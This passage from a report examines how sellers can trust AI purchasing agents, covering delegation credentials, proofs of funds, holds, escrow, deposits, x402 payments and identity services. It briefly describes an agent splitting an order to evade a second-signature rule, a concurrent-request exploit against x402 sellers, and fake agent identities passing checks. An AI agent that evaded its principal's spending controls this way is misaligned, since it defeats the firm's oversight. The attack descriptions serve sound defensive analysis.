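A payment to a new payee counts as high-risk, so the design is less useful at first contact than it appears. Jane's agent may pay only approved cloud vendors by itself, and a request to pay $50,000 to a new one goes to Jane and the second approver. Under the same rules, the supplier would have to wait for a person at the firm to approve the $80,000 server order. That is sensible for such a large sum, but it prevents the instant dealing between strangers expected under this view.

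The design also fits payment better than credit. Blackburn and colleagues intend it for other important actions too, but its transaction rules cover only bank transfers, cards and digital currencies. A supplier that gives 30 days' credit wants the assurance when it accepts the order, a month before payment is made. Existing bank interfaces generally don't accept ChainIT's credentials, so each needs an adapter. Anyone checking the credentials also has to trust ChainIT's signing keys.

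### Mandates for shoppers

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for people who ask an agent to buy something. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two signed mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay.

If the shopper is present, she signs for the finished basket. If she wants the agent to buy in her absence, she signs open mandates, which contain her conditions and the agent's public key. Once the agent finds something suitable, it signs closed mandates for that one basket, and the merchant checks them against her conditions. The merchant also signs the basket, and both closed mandates contain a hash of it, so nobody can reuse them for a different purchase. The shopper must approve on a screen that runs on ordinary code, because AP2 treats every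 language model as a possible attacker.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes both kinds of limit from the worked example. A verifier can check a single payment against its allowed range using the mandate alone. To check a budget for repeated payments, the verifier must keep a running total of approved amounts. The budget is part of the payment mandate, which the payment companies check. That works for cards, because the same companies can see every payment under the mandate. But if a firm buys from two suppliers on invoice, neither supplier sees the other's order and no payment company adds them up.

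Even a simple spending limit is easy to get wrong. The documentation defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets it to 100.50. A manager who entered 90000 and meant dollars would let the agent spend only $900.

AP2 covers only part of a company's delegation chain. It leaves out delegation from one agent to another, and it starts from a user's approval without establishing where the user's own authority comes from. Someone must also vouch for that approval, either an outside issuer that gives users their credentials or the company that provides the agent. If agent providers do this, the supplier must decide whether to trust each one.

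The limits on goods don't suit first contact well either. A shopper can list acceptable items by their identifiers, often the merchant's product codes, but a firm that hasn't found its supplier yet doesn't know the codes. An AP2 payment mandate can carry a later payment date, so the firm could sign for a payment due in 30 days. The signed mandate would be good evidence that the firm agreed to pay, but not that it will have the money.

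AP2 is not yet a finished standard. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that a FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would review and develop it. Lumar, a website-analysis company that tracks such protocols, listed AP2 on 28 July 2026 as in early pilots, with no verified production use by a third party. This is weak evidence because it comes from one vendor's tracker, and the pilots may have progressed since.

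The card standards body EMVCo is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to look up what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (October 2026). These companies don't routinely exchange that information today.

### Asking for proof, and proving a role

x401 gives a website a standard way to ask an agent who authorised it. Proof, an identity company, launched it in June 2026. According to Biometric Update, the answer can cover a person's identity, the organisation they belong to, or their power to sign for it. Proof runs the first live implementation, which verifies people's identities, and plans to submit x401 to the FIDO Alliance. A supplier could use x401 to ask whether the manager may sign for the firm, but it would still need an answer from an issuer that knows.

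The identity certificate in Wang (2026), in *AESP*, shows how little of this a stranger can check without such an issuer. AESP is a protocol for agents that spend from cryptocurrency wallets. The owner signs a certificate for each agent with:

- the agent's public key and the owner's,
- what the agent may do, such as pay or negotiate,
- the most it may spend in one transaction without review,
- the blockchains it may use,
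- a hash of its spending policy, and
- the dates on which the certificate begins and ends.

The supplier can confirm that the owner's key signed all this, but it must already trust that key. The supplier also can't read the policy from its hash.

AESP is more useful inside the firm. It allows up to five levels of delegation, and whatever an agent grants to a sub-agent comes out of its own budget. If an agent with $90,000 gives one sub-agent $50,000 and another $40,000, it has nothing left to hand out, and the three together can't exceed $90,000. An agent can also hold several policies, and a payment passes if any one of them allows it. So a manager who adds a $25,000 policy but forgets to delete an old one for $90,000 hasn't lowered the limit.

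Wang has published the software with 208 tests and has set targets for an evaluation. The targets are that AESP should block at least 90 percent of unauthorised transactions while blocking or delaying no more than 5 percent of legitimate ones. Even at 90 percent, a tenth of unauthorised orders would get past the automatic block, which is a lot when each is worth $80,000.

Credentials for company roles come closer to what a stranger needs. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the 20-character codes that identify companies in financial markets. Its vLEI is a signed, checkable version of the code. GLEIF authorises issuers, which give credentials to companies. A company can then have a credential issued to a person, stating their official role. A supplier that trusts GLEIF's key can therefore confirm that the firm exists and that a certain person is its finance director.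 But the supplier can't tell from her role whether the board has capped her orders at, say, $100,000. Bu lists the vLEI as one candidate for proving organisational authority, alongside OAuth and others.

Kalyanasundaram notes that every European Union member state must offer its citizens a digital identity wallet. A manager could use one to prove who she is, but not what the board has authorised her to order. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Business Wallet that companies could use to identify themselves, sign documents and exchange official records. If such a wallet also held the manager's mandate, it could cover the part of the chain of authority between the company and its staff.

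### Which steps have standards

Standards bodies have settled most of the formats, but the parts that deal with limits and long delegation chains are mostly drafts or single-vendor designs.

| Step | What is standardised | What is a draft, a prototype or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted issuer | The web's credential format | An agreed list of issuers |
| Company exists | Company identifiers such as GLEIF's | The European Business Wallet |
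| Officer may act | Role credentials in the vLEI | The officer's spending limits |
| Delegation chain | OAuth token exchange, which narrows authority one hop at a time | Chains of agents across companies; Wang has a prototype for one owner's agents |
| Limits | No common standard | AP2's payment ranges and budgets; reservation in Blackburn and colleagues and Wang |
| Revocation | A web format for publishing status lists | Prompt cancellation down a whole chain |
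| Approval of one order | EU payment rules that tie an approval to an amount and a payee | Approval of every detail, as in AP2 and Blackburn and colleagues |

Kalyanasundaram attributes the gap in revocation to the credential's main attraction, which is that the supplier can check it without contacting the issuer. Because the check doesn't involve the issuer, the issuer has no direct way to tell the supplier that a thief has taken over the agent.

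### Why a company's authority is harder to encode

When a shopper spends her own money, a fingerprint on her phone can be enough to prove what she agreed to. Proving what a company agreed to is more complicated, because its power to buy passes through its constitution, board and managers, under rules that differ by company and by country. Germany's commercial register, for instance, records whether a company's directors can sign alone or only together.

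A joint signature requires two different people, each with their own authority, to approve the same order, so checking that two keys are valid isn't enough. Blackburn and colleagues require each approver to sign the same hash, and don't accept a batch approval that isn't tied to the individual transactions. AP2 builds its mandates around a single user's approval, but it allows new types of condition, so a firm could define one that requires a second director's signature. However, verifiers must reject a mandate with a condition they don't recognise, so the mandate would work only with suppliers whose software supports the new condition.

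Many internal policies also depend on facts the supplier can't see. A firm may require three quotes before any large purchase, or let a deputy approve only while the finance director is on leave. Other rules are easy to evade if software applies them literally. If orders above $25,000 need a second signature, an agent can split the $80,000 order into four of $20,000 and pass the check every time. If it uses four suppliers, none of them can notice. Most firms would call that a breach, but their software would catch it only if it could recognise that the four orders belong together.

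Even the quarterly limit is ambiguous. If the agent orders servers on 20 December and the invoice falls due on 19 January, one accounting system may count the $80,000 in the old quarter and another in the new one. The board may never have decided which quarter should count.

A firm may also want to keep its limits private. A supplier that learns the agent can spend $90,000 has little reason to hold its price at $80,000. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose a zero-knowledge proof that would let the agent show that an order satisfies the firm's policy without revealing the limit. Their prototype supports the idea for a single request, but it doesn't yet bind the proof to the circumstances of the request. Their model covers one agent dealing with one verifier, not a longer delegation chain.

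The supplier may not need most of this. The firm could run its own rules, with all their exceptions, on its own system and sign one approval of the order with a key that the supplier can trace to the firm. Blackburn and colleagues likewise give the counterparty only the decision and the proof it needs. The supplier would then check the firm, the key, the order and whether the firm has cancelled the key, while the firm would answer for mistakes in its own rules. But anyone who steals the approval key can sign for any amount, because the supplier no longer sees the manager's $90,000 limit or the board's $100,000 limit and can't reject an order that exceeds them.

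## Showing or locking up the money and goods behind an offer

A valid signature gives the supplier a good claim to $80,000, but the firm's account may be empty. Another view is that the supplier should start with the money. A shop that takes cash doesn't look its customers up in a company register, and a supplier that already has the firm's $80,000 has little reason to. According to Biometric Update, most competitors of the credential company Indicio first establish that an agent can pay and deal with its identity afterwards.

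In the earlier figures, the supplier only broke even on a hundred strangers who asked for credit. Payment in advance removes the losses from the ten who wouldn't have paid. Even if 60 of the 90 honest buyers refuse, the other 30 bring in $240,000, without the supplier having to check a register, mandate or credit report.

The supplier still has to consider who is paying, since a thief may pay with someone else's money and the owner may get it back after the servers have shipped. Payment in advance also moves the risk to the buyer, who would have to ask whether the supplier exists, has the servers and will ship them. The US government's International Trade Administration tells exporters that a sale is a gift until the payment arrives, and that for importers a payment is a donation until the goods arrive.

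### One balance, five suppliers

A company register entry is equally true for everyone who reads it and will probably still be true next month, but a bank balance can change within the hour. A firm can show the same balance to several suppliers, and can move the money once they have seen it.

Suppose the firm has $100,000. It truthfully shows the balance to five suppliers on the same morning and orders $80,000 of servers from each, with valid signatures throughout. Each supplier sees enough money for its own order and ships on credit. The firm now owes $400,000 and has $100,000. If it pays one supplier in full and divides the rest equally, the other four each get $5,000 for servers that cost them $72,000.

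This can happen to an honest firm that expected its customers to pay in time. The running total described earlier can keep the firm's agents within a spending limit, but it doesn't set cash aside for any supplier. The firm's bank can't warn the suppliers because it doesn't see unpaid invoices.

Even a bank's answer can go out of date within hours. Under EU rules, a payment company that is about to start a payment can ask the customer's bank whether the account holds enough, and the bank must immediately answer yes or no. Malta's central bank asked the European Banking Authority about cases where the bank correctly answers yes, but payments already in the queue then bring the balance below the amount needed. The Authority replied that a bank must count queued payments if it would count them when deciding whether to carry out its own customer's payments. The bank still can't count payments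 the firm hasn't ordered yet. For card purchases, the EU rules also don't let the bank block the money when it gives this answer.

There are several ways to show or set aside the $80,000, and they differ in how long the supplier can rely on them and what the firm gives up:

| Method | What the supplier has | How long it lasts | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The firm's word | No time at all | Nothing |
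| Attestation by a bank or wallet service | A third party's word that the balance was high enough | The moment of the check | Some privacy |
| Threshold proof | Mathematical evidence that the balance was high enough | The moment of the check | Very little |
| Hold | Money that the bank has reserved for this supplier | Usually days, sometimes 30 | Use of the money |
| Escrow | Money in a third party's hands | Until delivery or a deadline | Use of the money, and usually a fee |
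| Letter of credit | A bank's own promise to pay | Until the letter expires | A fee, and most grounds for stopping payment |
| Prepayment | The money | For good, unless someone reverses the payment | The money, before it has the goods |

The order is roughly from weakest to strongest for the supplier. *Export Payments*, a guide from EXIM, the US export credit agency, also ranks cash in advance as safest for the seller, followed by letters of credit. Open account, the 30 days' credit in the example, ranks fourth of five.

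### Showing the money

The firm's bank could sign a statement that the account held $100,000 at nine on Monday morning. A service can produce such statements automatically for money on a public blockchain. Borthwick's *How Two AI Agents Verify Each Other Before Sharing Data* describes one that checks wallets before two agents start talking. Each agent presents its wallet address. The service reads the blockchain and signs a pass or fail for each condition, such as holding at least 80,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Neither agent learns the other's exact balance. Either can ask for a new check at any time, and the session ends if a wallet no longer passes.

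The article promotes the service and suggests using it to negotiate bulk purchases without bank statements or credit checks. Repeated checks protect a supplier that is still negotiating, but ending the session can't recover servers it has already shipped. Borthwick's steps also don't include a signature made with the wallet's own key, so an agent could present a rich stranger's address, which anyone can find on a public blockchain.

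A threshold proof shows that a balance exceeds some amount without revealing the balance. *Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* (2025) describes one in which the buyer's software proves that:

- a certain transaction is in a Bitcoin block,
- the transaction paid out more than the threshold, and
- the buyer knows the private key that controls the money.

The supplier sees the threshold, the proof and public data about the blocks, but not the transaction or the amount. These checks show only that the money once reached the buyer's key, so the supplier also needs evidence that the buyer hasn't spent it since.

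A screenshot of a firm's bank balance is easy to forge. A recording of the firm's encrypted connection to the bank's website is no better evidence, because the firm's computer and the bank's server share the same secret keys, so the firm could have written the bank's side itself. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) solves this by having the verifier's software help set up the connection and withhold part of the key until the firm has committed to the data it received, after which the firm can't change it. The firm could then prove that its balance is above $80,000 without disclosing the exact balance, and the bank wouldn't have to cooperate. In tests over a wide-area network, setting up the connection and sending the query took about five seconds, and generating the proofs took 3 to 13 seconds.

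The proof must also show where on the page the number appeared, or a firm could pass off last month's balance as today's. DECO handles this, but it assumes the website is honest, so the supplier must still decide which banks to accept.

In the five-supplier example, each supplier could get a perfect proof that the firm has more than $80,000, but none could tell that all five proofs relied on the same account. A designer could add a tag that stays the same in every proof from one account, but the suppliers would then need a shared list of tags and a way to clear them once the firm has paid.

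### Setting the money aside

With a hold, the bank reserves money for one supplier, who collects it later. If the firm gives one supplier an $80,000 hold on its $100,000, a second supplier's request for the same amount fails because only $20,000 is left. A hold therefore prevents the five-supplier problem, which no proof of the balance can prevent.

Card holds are short, though. The payment company Stripe says a hold for an online card payment usually lasts seven days. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives two to five days for most cards used in person, and up to 30 days for most yen payments in Japan. Stripe's *Extended authorizations* describes in-person holds of up to 30 days for some card brands and types of business, such as hotels. A supplier that gives buyers 30 days from delivery to pay would need an even longer hold. A 30-day hold would also cost the firm the benefit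 of credit, worth about $660 on $80,000 at 10 percent annual interest.

Escrow protects the firm as well as the supplier. A third party holds the $80,000, pays the supplier when the servers arrive, and refunds the firm if they don't. Somebody has to decide whether they arrived, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes leaving this to software. The two sides write the contract in a language that a machine can check, and an isolated program, whose code both can verify, holds the money. The program releases the money once it has a proof that the contract's goal is met, and otherwise refunds it at the deadline. This suits goals that software can observe, such as a confirmed booking. For a pallet of servers, the program would have to rely on a report from the courier or the firm.

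Virtuals Protocol, a system for trade between AI agents, has another agent assess the work before the escrow pays out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that both sides must trust this evaluator. A dishonest seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly run it, or rig the assignment so that an evaluator the seller controls gets the job. The seller could also fill the pool of evaluators with Sybil identities, which are accounts that look independent but belong to one party.

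A letter of credit lets the firm pay later while the supplier relies on the firm's bank, which promises to pay the supplier $80,000 in exchange for certain documents, such as an invoice and a carrier's receipt. New York State Senate's *Issuer's rights and obligations*, a section of the state's commercial code, requires the bank to pay if the documents appear on their face to comply strictly with the letter. The bank has up to seven business days to examine them. The letter can set a later payment date, so the bank could commit itself when the servers ship and pay 30 days later. The firm must reimburse the bank by the day the bank pays.

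According to the official comment on the code that the D.C. Council publishes, a bank that issues a letter of credit can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the supplier broke the sales contract, unlike the guarantor in an ordinary American guarantee, who can often use the buyer's own excuses. The bank can still refuse in cases of fraud or forgery, but if the servers are merely faulty, the firm may have to pay first and sue later. EXIM's *4 international methods of payment for exporters* recommends letters of credit when a foreign buyer's credit record is hard to get, but warns that they are complicated and expensive. They could make sense for an $80,000 order, but not if the agent expects an answer in seconds.

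### Prepayment by software

x402 is a protocol that makes payment part of a request to a website. A developer first puts an allowance in the agent's wallet. When the agent asks for something, such as a page of market data, the website replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation. An intermediary known as a facilitator checks the signature and the balance and then moves the money on a blockchain. The seller doesn't need an account or a contract with the buyer.

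Some sellers deliver after the check but before the money moves, so they give credit for a few seconds. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how a dishonest buyer could exploit this. They used a variant of x402 in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges the actual price afterwards. With an allowance of one cent, they sent 50 requests at once to an AI service. Every request passed because each was checked against the same unspent cent, and the service delivered nearly five cents' worth of answers. Only 4 of the 50 payments went through, for about a tenth of a cent in total. This is the five-supplier problem with one seller, over a few seconds instead of a month.

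Under 1 percent of the listed services that the researchers examined use that variant, but fixed-price payments had a similar weakness. When the researchers sent 20 simultaneous requests with one authorisation, the seller delivered twice for a single payment in 6 percent of rounds. They recommend that sellers start costly work only after the payment has been confirmed or the money locked. A supplier of servers can easily do this, since waiting a minute for $80,000 to arrive is a negligible delay.

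Prepayment still leaves the buyer exposed. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, lists what market participants need to know besides whether payment was made, including who authorised it, within what limits, and whether the seller delivered.

### How large a deposit must be

A deposit can be smaller than the full price, because it only has to make cheating unprofitable on average. Suppose the firm accepts the servers, falsely claims that a tenth of them arrived broken, and refuses to pay $8,000 of the bill. An arbitrator detects such false claims 80 percent of the time and then gives the firm's deposit to the supplier. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *q* the probability of punishment and *D* the deposit. On average, the firm gets *G* − *q* × *D* from cheating, which is negative if *D* is larger than *G*/*q*. Here the deposit must exceed $8,000 / 0.8, or $10,000.

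This assumes the firm keeps the $8,000 even when it loses the deposit. If the arbitrator also orders the firm to pay the rest of the bill, it gains $8,000 from cheating only one time in five, and any deposit above $2,000 is enough.

No reasonable deposit deters a thief who wants the whole order. If the thief can resell the servers for $70,000, the deposit must exceed $70,000 even when punishment is certain. If *q* is 0.8, it must exceed $87,500, which is more than the price, so the buyer might as well pay in advance. Deposits also fail when a breach is hard to prove. If the supplier can prove only one false claim in twenty, the deposit must exceed $160,000 to deter a false claim worth $8,000.

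An honest firm may be unable to afford the deposit, or may decide it isn't worth making. At 10 percent interest, locking up $10,000 for 30 days costs about $82, much less than the $660 the credit is worth. Locking up $80,000 costs the full $660. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a market in which AI agents must deposit money before they work. In its main case, a larger deposit never makes cheating profitable where it wasn't before. That result assumes locking up the deposit costs less than the agent earns from honest work. If it costs more, deposits could make cheating more likely, because an agent that loses money by working honestly has less reason to stay honest. The paper leaves that case for future work.

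A deposit can also back too many promises at once. If the same $10,000 covers five orders, the firm gains $40,000 by cheating on all of them and can lose only $10,000. The design in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) can have a similar problem. A company that offers an agent records a promise about it and deposits a reserve at least as large as one payout. A user who thinks the company broke the promise files a challenge, and the system sets the payout aside until verifiers decide. If the reserve covers only one payout and two users have valid claims, the second may get nothing unless the company adds money. The design also makes users post a bond with each challenge, which discourages false ones. The supplier in the example would need a similar deterrent, since it gains $10,000 whenever it persuades the arbitrator that an honest firm cheated.

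In other trades, a third party's money often backs a promise. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that in construction, an insurer or similar company backs the contractor's promise with a performance bond. For AI agents, it proposes combining escrow, collateral and an underwriter, so that an agent wouldn't have to lock up the whole sum itself.

### Stock, delivery capacity, licences and computing power

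If the firm pays in advance, it needs to know that the supplier has servers to send. Goods are harder to prove than money because usually only the seller keeps the count. Indicio suggests that sellers prove their inventory with machine-verifiable claims, according to Biometric Update. A signed stock list shows who issued it, but the servers may not be in stock, or the seller may have promised them to other buyers. An independent warehouse could give better evidence by holding the servers and agreeing to release them only to the firm, which amounts to escrow for goods.

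Advertised capacity is often missing. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the main catalogue of services that accept x402 payments. It listed 25,163 services on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments, but only 811 different recipients. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. The researchers then sent one request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, and 474 replied with a live request for payment. A single attempt may miss a site that is briefly down, and a site that asks for payment may still be unable to deliver.

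Delivery capacity has the same weakness as a bank balance, because a courier with ten vans can promise them to thirty customers. A booking for a particular van on a particular day works like a hold, but only if the courier honestly records every booking in one calendar. Licences are easier to check because a public authority issues them and can often confirm that they are valid. New promises don't use up a licence to trade, though the authority can withdraw it. If a licence covers a fixed quantity, such as the export of 100 servers, the buyer must also ask how much of it is left.

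Computing power is the hardest of these to set aside. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests compute bonds, in which an agent deposits hours of processor time or credits for running AI models and loses them if it breaks a contract, but leaves the details to future work. Unused processor time can't be saved the way money can, so a supplier that reserves machines as a bond loses their output even if it keeps the contract. Credits are only as reliable as the company that must honour them.

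It is also hard to tell afterwards how much computing went into a result. Many AI models do hidden reasoning before they answer, so two answers that look the same can cost very different amounts to produce. Ling and colleagues proved that a price based only on the visible answer can't be fair for both. If one costs nine times as much as the other, any single price is either at least three times the cost of the cheaper answer or at most a third of the cost of the more expensive one. A seller can therefore lose money even when the buyer prepays.

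### What agents use today

x402 is the most visible payment system for agents, and its headline numbers are large. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from the blockchain analysts Chainalysis. Payments on Base grew from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to a total of more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87 percent were for less than ten cents. Around 90 percent of the active wallets that qualified for the count received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests that their owners use them for continuing work. The foundation that runs the protocol has 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

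A count of payments is poor evidence of trade, because anyone can pay themselves. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. They found that 21 percent were fictitious, with the money returning to the same wallet or circulating in a closed group, and 64 percent stayed within linked groups of wallets. Some of those groups may be legitimate platforms moving customers' money internally, but those transfers aren't sales either. Faking payments is nearly free because the facilitators pay the transaction fees, which came to about $356,000 for all the payments traced, or a quarter of a cent each.

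Ling and colleagues estimate the value of independent payments at between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure, enough for two of the $80,000 server orders, includes only money they could show had reached a service they could name. The upper figure includes everything they couldn't show to be fictitious.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for the blockchain analysts TRM Labs, estimates how much of $52.7 million in payments across three blockchains came from AI agents. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. The test excludes wallets that always pay the same price, so it would miss an agent that keeps buying from one fixed-price service. Visa gives a lower adjusted total for x402, about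 $15 million over 109.6 million transactions.

These figures show that software can prepay a stranger a few cents at a time, but they are weak evidence about larger orders. The average payment in Ling and colleagues' data was 32 cents, and an $80,000 order is 250,000 times that. A buyer who loses 32 cents to a dishonest seller can go elsewhere, so small payments work without escrow, deposits or proof that the seller can deliver. There is less evidence on wallet attestations, since Borthwick gives no figures for how many agents use the service or how often a wallet that passed later failed to pay.

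## Paying a third party to vouch for the principal

A deposit or a hold ties up the firm's money, and many firms ask for credit because they need that money elsewhere. The older solution is to have somebody who already knows the firm vouch for it. A shop accepts a card from a customer it has never seen because it relies on the customer's bank. A supplier buys a report from a credit bureau, which has collected payment records from many other suppliers.

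People who want third parties to vouch for the principals of AI agents argue first that it would save money. Suppose a firm's AI purchasing agent approaches 50 suppliers, and a proper investigation of the firm takes $300 of staff time. If every supplier investigates, they spend $15,000 in total to learn the same thing. A specialist could investigate once and sell the answer to each supplier for $10.

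The specialist may also know things that no supplier could find out for $300. The firm's bank, for example, sees wages leave the account on Friday. A service that all the suppliers consult would see their enquiries, so it could notice a firm with $100,000 asking five suppliers for $80,000 each on the same morning, which proofs of the balance can't reveal. The supplier also has fewer parties to judge, because it can form an opinion of a dozen banks and bureaus but not of every firm that might send an agent.

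### What the services take in and give out

Companies sell such services under the name "know your agent", after "know your customer", the identity checks that banks run on new customers. The credit bureau Experian has announced one called Agent Trust. According to The Paypers, Experian links a consumer's verified identity, device and agent, then issues a token that confirms the identity and contains an estimate of the transaction's fraud risk. A registry also gives each agent a trust score that changes with the agent's behaviour.

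Experian's partners supply other parts of the framework. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant check through Visa's network that an agent is legitimate and may act for a consumer. Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of internet traffic, enforces these checks at the edge of its network. Experian is still developing the framework and hasn't said when it will go on sale.

The identity company Shufti launched its own service in October 2026, for businesses as well as consumers. According to the company's description in Help Net Security's *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions*, Shufti verifies the person or business behind the agent and records a mandate with the permitted actions, limits and expiry date. It gives the agent a credential that expires and that Shufti can revoke. It recognises known agents by name, judges unfamiliar ones by their behaviour,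 and gives every agent a trust score. If an agent requests something outside its mandate or above a risk threshold, the person who authorised it must take a selfie that proves a live human is present.

In the example, the firm would go through Shufti's business checks, and the supplier could demand the manager's selfie for any order above $25,000. That would stop many of the impostors in the FBI's warning. Neither offer, as described, includes a check on whether the principal can pay, so a supplier giving credit would still need a credit report or a bank's assurance.

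These services have little track record with agents so far. The credential company Indicio already supplies airlines, airports and financial institutions with credentials for people. According to Biometric Update, it has demonstrated an AI agent verifying a human's credential, but it is still only planning for two agents to authenticate each other. Biometric Update also reports that the security company DataDome tested fake agent identities and got them through on roughly 80 percent of the sites it tried. There is plausibly demand for checks, then, but nobody has published how accurate the new ones are.

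### A fact, a score or a guarantee

One product name can cover three quite different things:

| Product | What the supplier gets | If the firm doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Checked fact | "This firm exists and this agent's key belongs to it" | The fact may still be true, and the supplier bears the loss |
| Score | "Firms like this one pay 98 times in 100" | The score may still be accurate, and the supplier bears the loss |
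| Guarantee | A promise to pay the supplier in stated circumstances | The guarantor pays if the circumstances match |

Experian's token and Shufti's service each combine a fact with a score. As reported, neither offer includes a payout to a business that relied on a wrong answer.

A supplier can show that a fact was wrong by finding the real owner of the key, but it can't show that a single score was wrong. If a service gives a firm a 98 percent chance of paying and the firm doesn't pay, the service can reply that this was one of the two in a hundred. Only someone who collects thousands of scores and outcomes can tell whether the scores are accurate. A score may also describe the purchasing agent rather than the firm that has to pay, and an agent with an excellent record can serve thousands of firms, one of which is about to go bankrupt.

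Guarantees differ in what triggers them. A service might certify that the firm had $100,000 on Monday and promise to pay if that was false. If it was true and the firm spent the money on Friday, the supplier gets nothing. A letter of credit covers that case because the bank promises the payment itself. An organization with "guarantee" in its name may not promise payment. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi, 2026) describes a proposed Japanese body, the Data Credit Guarantee Organization, which would verify sellers of data and what they sell. Its core job would be to check evidence, not to compensate anyone.

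### When a check is worth its price

Suppose the supplier would otherwise accept every stranger's order. Let

- *p* be the share of strangers who are bad,
- *s* the share of bad strangers that the check catches,
- *L* the loss on a bad order,
- *f* the share of good strangers that the check wrongly refuses,
- *V* the profit on a good order, and
- *c* the price of the check.

Per stranger, the check saves *p* × *s* × *L* on average. It costs *c*, plus the profit on the good customers it turns away. So it is worth buying when

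*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*

Suppose a supplier has safer customers than in the earlier figures. Only 2 percent of strangers are bad, a bad order costs $80,000 and a good one earns $6,000. The check catches 70 percent of the bad strangers and refuses 3 percent of the good ones. For each stranger checked, it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $80,000, or $1,120, and loses 0.98 × 0.03 × $6,000, or about $176, in profit from good orders. The check is therefore worth about $944 to the supplier.

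That is about 1.2 percent of the order. Ling and colleagues found an average payment of 32 cents. If the other proportions stay the same, a check on a payment of that size is worth less than half a cent.

Even a free check costs the supplier more than it saves if it refuses too many good strangers. With these figures, the most it can refuse without a net loss is 19 percent of them. That limit falls as bad strangers become rarer, and is 3 percent when about one in 310 strangers is bad.

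The formula overstates the check's value when strangers are very risky, because the supplier can refuse them all at no cost. With 10 percent bad strangers and the other figures unchanged, the formula gives $5,438. But without a check, this supplier would lose $2,600 on the average stranger, so it would refuse them all. Compared with refusing everyone, the check is worth up to $2,838.

The supplier should be most careful about *s*, since it depends on why customers turn out bad. Suppose half of them are impostors and the other half are real firms that run out of money. An identity check that catches every impostor has an *s* of only 0.5, and the supplier should pay at most $624 for it. Thieves also learn which checks they fail and avoid them, so an *s* measured on last year's fraud may be too high. If the seller of a check publishes neither *s* nor *f*, the supplier has to guess both.

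The same figures give the price of a guarantee. Six strangers in a thousand are bad and pass the check, so covering their orders in full costs the guarantor an average of 0.006 × $80,000, or $480 per stranger, before its own expenses. A guarantor that knows its check is worse than advertised will charge more or refuse to sell, so the price of a guarantee is useful evidence of how good the check is.

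### Who pays the certifier

If the firm pays for its own certificate, the certifier earns a fee by passing it and usually loses one by refusing. If the supplier pays, the certifier may instead have a reason to refuse too many firms, because the supplier notices every bad customer that gets through but rarely hears about the good ones turned away.

Website seals in the 2000s are the best-documented case of certificates that the certified party pays for. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine each charged websites thousands of dollars a year, up to $7,999 at TRUSTe, for a badge about their handling of personal data. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with a badge behaved better, using tests of about half a million of the most popular websites by SiteAdvisor, which had Edelman on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address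 to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) failed, compared with 2.5 percent of the sites without one. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it a little less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity, and when the comparison covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

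BBBOnLine did better, with 3 failures among 287 sites, or 1 percent. It evaluated applicants in detail and required them to join a local Better Business Bureau, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports. With so few failures, though, the difference wasn't statistically significant and may be due to luck. The detailed evaluation was also slow. BBBOnLine reported only 631 privacy certificates in all and later closed the programme to new applicants.

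Edelman thinks that TRUSTe's reputable early members gave its seal a good reputation, and that less trustworthy sites then bought the seal to benefit from it. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. This comparison assumes that each site's behaviour stayed the same.

TRUSTe faced few consequences for its mistakes. In its terms, it told users not to rely on its certifications. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable for negligence and publishing the complaints against the sites they certify.

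TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version came out. It wrote that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal, that every certified site had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The point about privacy is reasonable, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week. But then visitors who took the seal as a sign of general honesty were relying on something nobody had checked. TRUSTe added that it had never certified one of the four bad sites Edelman had named, and that the site was on its customer list only because of a database error. An agent that checked the list would have got a wrong answer from the certifier itself.

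### The company name in the address bar

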